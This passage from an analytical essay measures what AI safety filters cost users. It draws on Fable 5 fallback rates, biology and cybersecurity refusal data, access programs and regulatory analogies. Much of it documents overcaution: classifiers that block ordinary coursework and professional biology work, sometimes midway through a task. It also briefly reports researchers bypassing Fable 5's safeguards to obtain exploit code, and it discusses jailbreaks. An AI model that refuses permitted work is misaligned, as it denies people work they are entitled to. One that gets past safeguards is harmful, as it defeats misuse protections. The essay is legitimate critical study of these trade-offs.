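| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%) and, with help, 32 of the other 195 (16%). If an unguarded model would have passed 42% of those 195 too, the filters lower the overall score by about 19 points for a customer with a fallback. If the flagged tasks were harder, and an unguarded model would also have passed only 16% of them, the filters don't lower that score at all. The published scores don't show which is closer to the truth. The 10.7% score may be too low even for a customer without a fallback, who could rephrase a blocked step and try again.

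Fallbacks also occurred in legal work, where few people would expect them. Counting them as failures lowered the score on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark from 6.67% to 5.83%, a loss of about one success in eight.

The overall index fell 1.02 points, from 67.87% to 66.85%. That is nearly five times the drop for Fable 5 in June, but Vals AI seems to have changed the index in between, since it now lists Fable 5 at 66.54%, down from 75% at launch. So the larger drop doesn't show that the filters had become stricter, and the newer model's lower index score doesn't mean that it is worse.

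A better comparison is between the guarded model, Fable 5.1, and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic figures reported by the technology site tbreak. The extra safeguards therefore lowered the score by 5.1 points. Fable 5 had scored 42.0%, so someone who upgraded from it to Fable 5.1 gained almost 14 points despite the filters.

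### Inside biology and cybersecurity

"Biology" and "cybersecurity" are too broad to describe what the classifiers blocked, because the test by seconds0 found large differences in blocking between neighboring subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 of the same questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's additional filters.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's filters |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
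| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifiers blocked more high-school biology questions than virology questions, but with only 15 questions from each subject, the difference could be chance. If both subjects were equally likely to trigger a block, a gap this large would still appear about one time in ten. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample. The test is much stronger evidence that the classifiers blocked ordinary coursework than that they treated it more strictly than virology.

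The zero for computer security is hard to reconcile with a claim that Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity questions. Vals AI wrote only of a high rate of refusals, "especially on bio and cyber-related questions". Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no refusals. Its benchmark tests whether a model can write safe code, whereas Anthropic aimed the classifiers at requests to find and exploit weaknesses. A programmer who fixes vulnerabilities and a tester who looks for them might both call their work cybersecurity, but they would report very different losses from the safeguard.

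Biologists saw similar differences with Fable 5.1. In 10,552 runs across LatchBio's benchmarks, the model refused every long task and nearly all tasks on the biosecurity and therapeutics tests, but never refused work on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. It would count genetic differences from a reference genome, but it refused some requests to interpret human genetic variants, including how they affect a person's response to drugs. Someone studying zebrafish development could therefore have found Fable 5.1 fully usable while a drug developer found it almost useless.

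The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, files and tools. On LatchBio's SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark. Opus 5, by contrast, refused more often in Claude Code on all the tests outside biosecurity. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed amount.

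One possible reason is that classifiers check more than the user's question. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report on Opus 5, explains that the checks on that model cover everything it reads, including files, search results and connected tools. If Fable 5.1's classifiers do the same, a harness that gives the model more biological data also gives it more material that could trigger them. LatchBio's results fit this explanation. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a file of a type used for single-cell data.

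A refusal at that stage harms the user more than one at the start, because the user has already waited and paid for the work and may lose it. A count of refused tasks weights both equally.

### The older model as the baseline

All these losses shrink or disappear if the baseline is Opus 4.8, the realistic alternative for an ordinary customer. A customer who is sent back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of sessions would otherwise have used it in all of them. On this view, people who complain about the 5% overlook the benefit of having Fable 5 in the remaining sessions.

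The effect of the baseline is easy to work out if the gap between the models is the same in every subject. In the table below, the unguarded model's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's. The gap and the fallback rates are invented.

| User | Requests that fall back | Loss against the unguarded model | Gain over Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Typical user | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
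| Biologist | 90% | 9.0 | 1.0 |

The last two columns always add up to 10, so anyone who knows the gap can convert one into the other. People who disagree about the baseline can therefore accept all the same measurements, but they are asking different questions. The gain over Opus 4.8 is the figure needed to decide whether Anthropic should have released Fable 5 at all, and nobody in the table would have been better off without the release. Deciding how wide the filter should be requires the loss or, better, a comparison with a narrower filter.

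The argument shows that the launch did biologists little harm, but not that the filter had to be so broad. Anthropic later wrote that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 during that time anyway, so they lost very little from the early launch, and everyone else got a better model. But Anthropic could also have launched with the broad filter and given vetted biologists a less restricted version on the same day. It announced a program of that kind at launch but had not yet opened it, and neither baseline counts the delay in opening it as a loss.

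The older model is also an imperfect baseline because it has filters of its own. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* (Wintermute et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and harness, and the Opus models were the strictest. Opus 4.8 may have answered all of seconds0's exam questions, but a biologist who asks an agent to carry out an analysis can expect more refusals. If each new model's safeguards are measured only against the last guarded model, the losses that the older filters caused are never counted.

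The argument also depends on flagged requests reaching the older model. A developer without a fallback gets a refusal where Opus 4.8 might have answered, which is a loss by either baseline. That developer could send all biology requests to Opus 4.8 from the start, but it is hard to predict which tasks a classifier will stop halfway through. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback for this reason.

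### From the hidden restriction to Fable 5.2

The first safeguard that Anthropic changed, the hidden restriction on AI development, had the smallest measured effect. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could still be large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected, compared with about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

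Most of the critics objected to the secrecy. Someone who got a poor answer to a question about training models couldn't tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it, so the doubt spread to people the restriction never affected. The best defense of hiding it is that evaders can learn from a visible block which wordings get through, so a hidden filter can be narrower. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new version. From then on, flagged requests about AI development went openly to Opus 4.8. Visible fallbacks can be better for users even if they happen more often, because users at least know when to look elsewhere.

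Other changes came without an announcement. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, but within days it got a normal answer, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports. Anthropic can adjust a classifier without changing the model's name, so a rate measured one week may be wrong the next.

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It later argued that the method had exposed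 no special capability, since much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

The 5% figure covers only sessions that took place, so it excludes losses from the suspension, which was also a safety measure. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 of its first 30 days. Assuming steady demand and a 5% fallback rate on the other 12 days, people went without Fable 5 in about 62% of the sessions they would otherwise have had.

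Access returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, stopped the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The additional flags affected programmers, whom the launch filters had mostly left alone.

Anthropic said in the same announcement that it blocked many of the harmless requests on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, so that a disguised attack is less likely to get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

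On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products in its tests. Flagged requests now went to the newer Opus 5. The company expected the biggest improvement in everyday questions about health and education, such as how to read a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

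The 85% drop is measured across all biology fallbacks, so the drop for any one group could differ. Suppose students and patients had 90 of every 100 fallbacks and professional researchers had the other 10. If the update removed 85 of the first group's fallbacks and none of the researchers', the total would fall by 85% but the researchers would see no change. They would then have 10 of the 15 remaining fallbacks.

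A similar figure for cybersecurity came with Fable 5.1 in September. MacRumors (2026) reported that Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer false positives, while tbreak described the figure as 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5. The two measures differ because interventions also include correctly blocked attacks. The figure also doesn't cover people who use the model through other software.

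The size of the reduction also depends on the starting point, because the July classifier had raised the rate of false alarms. If that rate had been 10 per 1,000 sessions at launch and 15 after July, a 60% cut from the July level would leave 6, which is only 40% below the launch level. In its system card, Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch but doesn't give the size of the change. It reports only that there are fewer false positives than before and that the safeguard triggers more often than on Opus 5.

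The system card also defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". The classifier is intended to block a vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus, so blocking it doesn't count as a false positive, even if the researcher is harmless. It would count under the broader definition used in the earlier sections, where any blocked harmless request is a false positive. The narrower definition explains how false positives could fall so far in the same release in which LatchBio found that the model would attempt only 7 of 100 tasks on one of its drug-development tests.

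Anthropic also responded to complaints about the 30-day data rule by announcing a system that would let business customers keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. The system was expected later in the year, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

The 5.2 generation also has a public and a restricted model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted model, which only vetted organizations can use, as the company's most capable for cybersecurity and life sciences research. The earlier percentages don't apply to Fable 5.2, the public model, because both the classifiers and the fallback model have changed since June.

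## How the measure shapes what AI labs do with a safeguard

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a broad biology filter, later narrowed it, and then began giving vetted scientists a version with looser limits. Each step makes sense under a different measure of the loss. The table pairs measures with remedies. These pairings are an inference from what each measure shows, and labs don't necessarily reason this way.

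| What the evaluator finds | Remedy it supports | A decision that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The average loss is low | Keep the safeguard | Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| The loss is high on one kind of task | Narrow the safeguard | Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026 |
| The loss is high for people the company can identify | Exempt them after vetting | Anthropic and OpenAI run access programs for biologists |
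| The largest loss is above a fixed limit | Reject the safeguard | No clear example |

Despite the low average, there was a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

The last row has no clear example because labs tend to put fixed limits on harm, not on lost usefulness. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A similar limit on lost usefulness might be that no field of legitimate research may lose more than half its successful answers. If Fable 5's biology filter had exceeded that limit, Anthropic would have had to delay the model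 for everyone, since it was unwilling to release the model without a filter.

A company can narrow a filter by making it more accurate. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block and described harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still caught most harmful requests and most dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad purposes.

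A company can also narrow a filter by forbidding less. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, false positives in cybersecurity fell by 60% partly because the company began to let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. That part of the drop came from a new judgment about risk rather than a better classifier. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) still went to an Opus model.

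In August, Anthropic described the 85% improvement in biology as a cut in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it described the same improvement as a cut in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, the calculation excludes professional researchers' questions.

Narrowing a filter can reduce the average loss by the same amount as exempting some users. In the running example, a biology filter makes 90 health users lose 5 points each and 10 virologists lose 60 points each. The company could make the filter more accurate on health questions, so that health users lose only 1 point each, or it could exempt six of the virologists. Either change would reduce the total loss by 360 points.

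| | Average loss (points) | Loss on virology (points) | Users who lose 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 1.05 | 60 | 10 |
| More accurate on health | 0.69 | 60 | 10 |
| Six virologists exempt | 0.69 | 24 | 4 |

Someone who saw only the average couldn't tell which remedy the company had chosen. The 24-point loss on virology is also misleading, because six virologists lose nothing and the four without an exemption still lose 60 points.

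### Who gets an exemption

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its rules. A researcher who is blocked despite doing nothing wrong still has to apply for an exemption.

Anthropic has one program for security work and another for biology. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", and that since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. Project Glasswing separately gives Mythos models to organizations that protect critical software. Anthropic has announced that it is expanding Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries.

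The Life Sciences Verification Program started later. When Anthropic offered discounted plans to academic and nonprofit laboratories in late August, biology and chemistry researchers could still use only its Opus-class models. By September 1, Anthropic had enrolled the program's first participants, but it did not say how many. Anthropic had developed the program with the US government, and at that point only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. The program is for professional research and development, and it relaxes only the biology safeguards. Vetted life scientists can now use the newer Mythos 5.2.

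OpenAI publishes more of its conditions. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on their organization's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The form also covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end their access without a refund. OpenAI has a separate application for its models most capable in biology.

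OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers more detailed answers on dual-use topics to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Neither page gives the number of institutions approved or turned away, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the affected researchers the programs help.

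Conditions like these leave out people who do legitimate work but can't prove it in the required form. An independent researcher has no institutional mission to cite. A three-person startup may have nobody to spare for monitoring insider threats. OpenAI's list of approved uses includes scientific education, but only if an institution supervises it, which rules out someone studying virology on their own. These people would also find it hard to get a large company's attention if a filter blocked their work.

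The companies have reasons to be strict about exemptions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists them as a possible, though unlikely, way for an attacker to get help with a weapon. Anthropic vetted exempt users by hand, checking whether the organization was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. It also paid outside firms to watch for the sale of access keys stolen from exempt organizations. Anyone who breaks into an exempt laboratory with poor security could gain the use of its exemption.

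Anthropic keeps even vetted users' data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which may be a problem for a laboratory with confidential results. Some security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would retain nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

### Judging protection by the worst case and cost by the average

When labs report on a safeguard, they usually judge its protection by whether anyone can get past it and its cost by how often it intervenes on average. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pairs Anthropic's launch claim that the fallback triggers in under 5% of sessions with its claim that testing found no universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field). The Fable 5.1 announcement likewise says that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" in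 its cybersecurity safeguards, and that users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session on average.

The published scores for the 5.2 models have a related gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The loss from the extra safeguards is 0.7 points, well within the random error that Anthropic gave for the same test in September. But Anthropic published only Mythos 5.2's scores on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, which cover fields where the safeguards restrict Fable most. Readers therefore can't calculate how much users of Fable, the public model, lose in those fields.

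A good argument for judging protection by the worst case is that attackers look for the weakest point, so the average attempt is a poor guide to what they can achieve. If a filter independently stops 95% of attempts, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one answer. A single answer may not be enough to build a weapon, and Anthropic expected attackers to need dozens over weeks or months. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for every question and share it with others. Ordinary users don't search for the questions a filter handles worst, so an average over their requests does reflect their experience.

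Misuse can also do far more harm than a wrongly blocked request. Anthropic said it accepted so many false positives in biology at launch because misuse could be catastrophic.

Labs guard against a limited set of attacks rather than every conceivable one. For its 2025 safeguards, Anthropic set out to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It explicitly did not require the safeguards to be 100% effective. This is a worst-case standard applied to a limited set of possibilities, which robust optimization calls an uncertainty set.

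Protection needs a worst-case measure because attackers choose their targets, and it should count for a lot because the possible harm is large. Neither point is a reason to report only the average loss, and a company can accept both and still publish the loss to virologists. If it reports only the average, the comparison leaves out large losses to small groups, and the filter seems to cause almost no loss.

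Some of those losses also affect safety. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and they have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A filter that slows such work may leave people less protected in the next outbreak. Anthropic recognizes this in cybersecurity, arguing that defenders need the most powerful tools too. So some of the losses to specialists should be counted against the protection a filter provides, and those losses could also be severe.

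The comparison also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it wasn't feasible to estimate that with confidence. A company can still work out how large a reduction in risk would justify a filter. Suppose a filter costs each of 10,000 biologists $5,000 a year in lost work, or $50 million in total, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. By a simple comparison of totals, the filter is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 20,000. People could then argue about whether the filter meets that threshold, but calculating the threshold requires the total cost to biologists, which can't be worked out from the share of sessions with a fallback.

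### What the safety frameworks require

The large labs have frameworks that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and what those safeguards must achieve. The frameworks are much more specific about harm than about what users lose because of the safeguards.

In a 2025 safeguards report interpreting its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic rejects extremely restrictive measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits", but it doesn't specify there whose costs count or how to add them up. When deciding how to respond to a new jailbreak, Anthropic considers four factors, including the effect on legitimate users. Its target for false positives was lower for the classifiers it planned to release than for an earlier system that outside testers had attacked, and it warned that the released version might therefore be less robust.

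OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it wrote that mitigations can slow innovation and reduce access to capabilities, and that developers should balance these effects against the risks. Microsoft rates the risk from a model's capabilities from low to critical under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, and it may give a model to trusted users before a general release.

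These texts set no unit for counting the usefulness that users lose and no rule for adding it up. A lab could therefore comply with its framework whether its filter took 1 point from everyone or 60 points from a few. Whoever evaluates the safeguard or writes the launch announcement can choose the measure.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

In 2025 OpenAI added limits to ChatGPT that imposed a small loss on each of a great many people and mostly benefited a much smaller number in serious distress, the opposite pattern to a biology filter. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. Over the following weeks OpenAI introduced parental controls and began sending emotionally sensitive messages to a more careful reasoning model, even if the user had picked another one. Some paying users complained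 that they were no longer getting the model they had chosen.

In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had just said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The share of messages was lower, at 0.05%, even though that figure also included implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

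Suppose the limits take one unit of usefulness from each of the other 798.8 million users. If we judge the limits by total benefit, they are justified only if the 1.2 million gain more than about 666 units each on average. That is plausible if one unit is a mild annoyance and the limits sometimes prevent a death. But the limits won't help everyone in the group, and if they help one person in a hundred, each of those people has to gain almost 67,000 units. The limits are much easier to justify if we compare individual complaints, as Scanlon does, because no ordinary user loses anything comparable to what a suicidal user might.

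Altman announced on October 14 that OpenAI would relax the limits. He wrote that the limits had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", and that the company had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. He also promised to treat adults like adults and to allow erotica for verified adults from December.

This was partly an exemption for a group that the company could identify, since it is much easier to check that someone is an adult than that they are not in distress. But age is a poor guide to distress, because adults can be suicidal too, and OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% was not limited to minors. The case for relaxing the limits on adults therefore depends heavily on Altman's claim that other measures had dealt with the serious problems.

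In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which users were under 18 and applying stricter limits to them. Adults whom the system misclassified could restore full access by proving their age, for example with a selfie. This is also a form of vetted access, but ordinary people can get it without the support of an institution. The promised erotica did not arrive in December, and in March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

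In February OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The model had a warm style, and some users had become attached to it. OpenAI pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not present the withdrawal as a safety measure, but the figure has the same weakness as a low fallback rate. In a service with 800 million users, 0.1% is 800,000 people, and many of them presumably preferred GPT-4o to the alternatives.

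### How to game each measure

A company can improve any of these measures without making the safeguard better for the people it affects most. A team that tunes a filter to meet a target may do this by accident.

The simplest way to lower an average is to move losses onto a small group. Suppose the company in the running example adjusts its filter so that health users lose 3 points instead of 5 and virologists lose 70 instead of 60. The average loss falls from 1.05 to 0.97 points. But the model answered only 70% of virology questions correctly without the filter, so virologists now get no correct answers. Anthropic's early classifiers, which rarely blocked ordinary conversations but often blocked difficult chemistry questions, show how a team could drift toward this result.

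Growth in the number of users also lowers the average loss. If 1,000 more programmers join the service and the filter never affects them, the average halves to about 0.53 points, although no existing user is better off. An average per session also depends on when the software starts a new session. If it starts one after ten idle minutes instead of an hour, there will be more sessions and probably a smaller share with a fallback.

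If the rule limits the loss on the worst task, a company can pass by merging categories. Suppose no task may lose more than 20 points. The original filter fails because of virology, but if the company combines virology and health into "life sciences", the merged category loses 10.5 points and the filter passes. Critics of a filter can split categories to make it fail.

A company can lower its measured per-user loss by changing which users it counts. For example, it could survey only the biologists it has approved for special access, who have few complaints once they are approved. It could also exclude blocks that it intended, as Anthropic's definition of a false positive does. If the measure counts only refusals, a company can improve its result by giving vague answers instead of refusing.

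Reporting both the average loss and the largest loss makes some of this harder. The change that moved losses from health users to virologists lowered the average but raised the largest loss from 60 to 70 points, so anyone who saw both figures would notice. Merging categories is harder to catch because it doesn't change the average, which is another reason to fix the categories in advance.

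## How the measure shapes what governments require

Almost every safety regulation makes somebody worse off, so governments had to decide how to add up uneven losses long before AI. Many use a net-benefit test, in which an agency estimates everyone's gains and losses in money and approves the rule if the total gains exceed the total losses.

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks justified this test in 1939. Under the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate everyone who loses and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. If a rule is worth $10 each to a million people and costs one small company $9 million, it passes by $1 million, even if the company goes bankrupt. The test relies on the same premises as the argument for averaging losses, plus the assumption that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

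### Extra weight for poorer people

In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires agencies to choose the approach with the largest net benefits, unless a law requires something else. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, explained how to calculate net benefits in Circular A-4, issued in September 2003. Under that version, a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. Agencies separately describe how the effects fall on different groups, and this description can influence officials but does not change the total.

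In November 2023 OMB published a revision that let agencies give more weight to the gains and losses of poorer people:

weight = (median income ÷ the group's income)^e.

The exponent e reflects how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as income rises. If e is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. The 2023 circular set e at 1.4, so a $1 loss to someone with half the median income counted as $2.64, and the same loss to someone with twice the median income counted as 38 cents.

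On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. The same order required agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one. It also limited the total cost of new regulations, whatever their benefits.

The British government has moved the other way. The Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising policies and spending, has long allowed similar weights, and its 2022 edition used an exponent of 1.3. *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the Treasury published a new edition in February 2026 that is 40% shorter. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition more strongly encourages officials to use the weights where relevant.

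The exponent has no agreed value. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers how to compare present and future benefits, assumes 1.0 but also lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Differences of that size can decide whether a rule passes. Suppose a government considers requiring identity checks for a medical chatbot. The checks would prevent $100 million a year in fraud losses among people with the median income. They would also impose costs of $45 million a year on people with half that income, who more often lack the right documents.

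| Exponent | Weight on the poorer group's loss | Weighted loss ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1.00 | 45 | +55 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 90 | +10 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 111 | −11 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 119 | −19 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 127 | −27 |

The rule passes without weights but fails with the exponent in the 2023 circular. The result changes at an exponent of about 1.15, which is well within the range economists have proposed.

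Income weights wouldn't necessarily help the people who lose most from an AI safeguard. If a biology filter costs a virologist with twice the median income $10,000 in lost work, the 2023 formula counts that as about $3,800, so the filter looks cheaper than it would unweighted. A tail average would highlight the same loss because it is large, whatever the virologist earns. An agency that cares about both poverty and concentrated losses therefore needs both adjustments.

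Another problem is that an agency may be unable to estimate the benefits of safeguards against catastrophe. For such cases, the 2003 circular suggests a threshold analysis, like the earlier calculation of how much a filter would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to justify its cost to biologists.

### Airbags that killed children

US regulators have already dealt with a safeguard that worked well on average but had terrible results for a small group. In 1991 Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by the 1998 model year, and in light trucks a year later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested them with a dummy the size of an average man, including tests in which the dummy wore no seat belt and the car hit a wall at up to 30 miles per hour.

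To catch an unbelted man in time, an airbag has to inflate very fast. That force could kill a child close to the dashboard or a short driver close to the steering wheel. Many of the victims died in low-speed crashes that they would probably have survived without the airbag. These are NHTSA's figures up to April 1, 2000:

| | Lives saved (estimate) | Confirmed deaths caused by airbags |
|---|---|---|
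| Drivers | 4,496 | 60 |
| Front passengers | 807 | 98 |
| Total | 5,303 | 158 |

Airbags saved about 34 people for each person they killed. The ratio was 75 to 1 for drivers but 8 to 1 for passengers, and 92 of the 98 passengers killed were children. The ratios are rough, because NHTSA estimated the lives saved statistically but confirmed the deaths by investigating individual crashes.

One group of passengers was worse off overall, which even the passenger figure doesn't show. In 1997 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that passenger airbags reduced front passengers' deaths in frontal crashes by 18% but raised the risk of death for children under 10 in that seat by 34%. Parents could avoid the danger by putting children in the back, and NHTSA required new warning labels, but not every parent followed the advice and some vehicles had no back seat.

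Removing airbags would have spared these children at the cost of many more adult lives. NHTSA instead made three changes that kept most of the protection:

- In March 1997 it changed its test so that manufacturers could quickly make airbags 20–35% less forceful.
- From January 1998 it let some owners have a switch installed to turn an airbag off. Owners had to state on a form that they or their passengers belonged to a risk group, such as drivers who couldn't sit at least 10 inches from the airbag.
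- In May 2000 it required more advanced airbags, which manufacturers would phase in from the 2004 model year. The new tests added dummies representing a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman.

The airbag switches resemble the access programs that AI companies run for biologists, but they were much easier to get. A short driver only had to describe the problem on a form, but a biologist applying to OpenAI needs an institution with a suitable mission. The difference is partly justified, because a driver who lies to get a switch mostly endangers people in their own car, while a lie that gets someone past a biology filter might endanger everybody.

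The new dummies probably matter more as a precedent. When tests used one dummy, a manufacturer could pass by protecting an average man, even if the design was dangerous for a child, but once they used several, it had to meet a separate limit for each size of person. A government could regulate AI filters in the same way, by limiting the loss in each of several fields instead of the average loss.

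NHTSA expected weaker airbags to protect some unbelted adults less well, but in its 2006 evaluation it found that the redesigned airbags of the late 1990s gave adults about the same protection as the older design. For children in the front seat, the redesigned airbags lowered the risk of death in frontal crashes by 45%.

Regulators would find it harder to repeat this with AI. NHTSA could compare the deaths airbags caused with the deaths they prevented, and could investigate a crash to find out whether the airbag had killed someone. The losses from an AI filter are mostly delayed or abandoned work, which leaves no accident report, and nobody can count the catastrophes the filter prevented.

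### What would the EU AI Act cost a small company?

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, puts its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. The argument about its cost concerned money spent on compliance, which Leike would call a development tax, rather than lost performance. The two sides also disagreed about whose costs to count and how to combine them.

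*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission, estimated how much staff time companies would need to meet five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. For a system worth €170,000, meeting all five would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the system's value, if the company wasn't already doing any of this work.

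The Commission published much lower figures with its proposal. It put the cost of supplying an average high-risk system at €6,000–7,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. These figures left out the cost of a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking and documenting a company's products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said including it would be "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures.

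#### Two much larger figures

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry US think tank ITIF, used the same study to produce far higher figures. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also estimates that a "typical" small or mid-sized company deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of profits for a business with a turnover of €10 million.

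CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion appeared to come from applying the 17% to all AI investment, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems. The study had assumed these were 10% of AI systems, and the Commission expected 5–15%. The 17% was also too high for any company that already met some of the requirements.

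Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35% of the European economy were exposed. A Commission official answered that only some uses of AI in those sectors would be high-risk. Even if Mueller is right about the 35%, that doesn't support a calculation that covers everything:

| Share of AI investment covered | Cost over five years, at the full 17% |
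|---|---|
| 100% | €31 billion |
| 35% | €10.9 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion |
| 5% | €1.6 billion |

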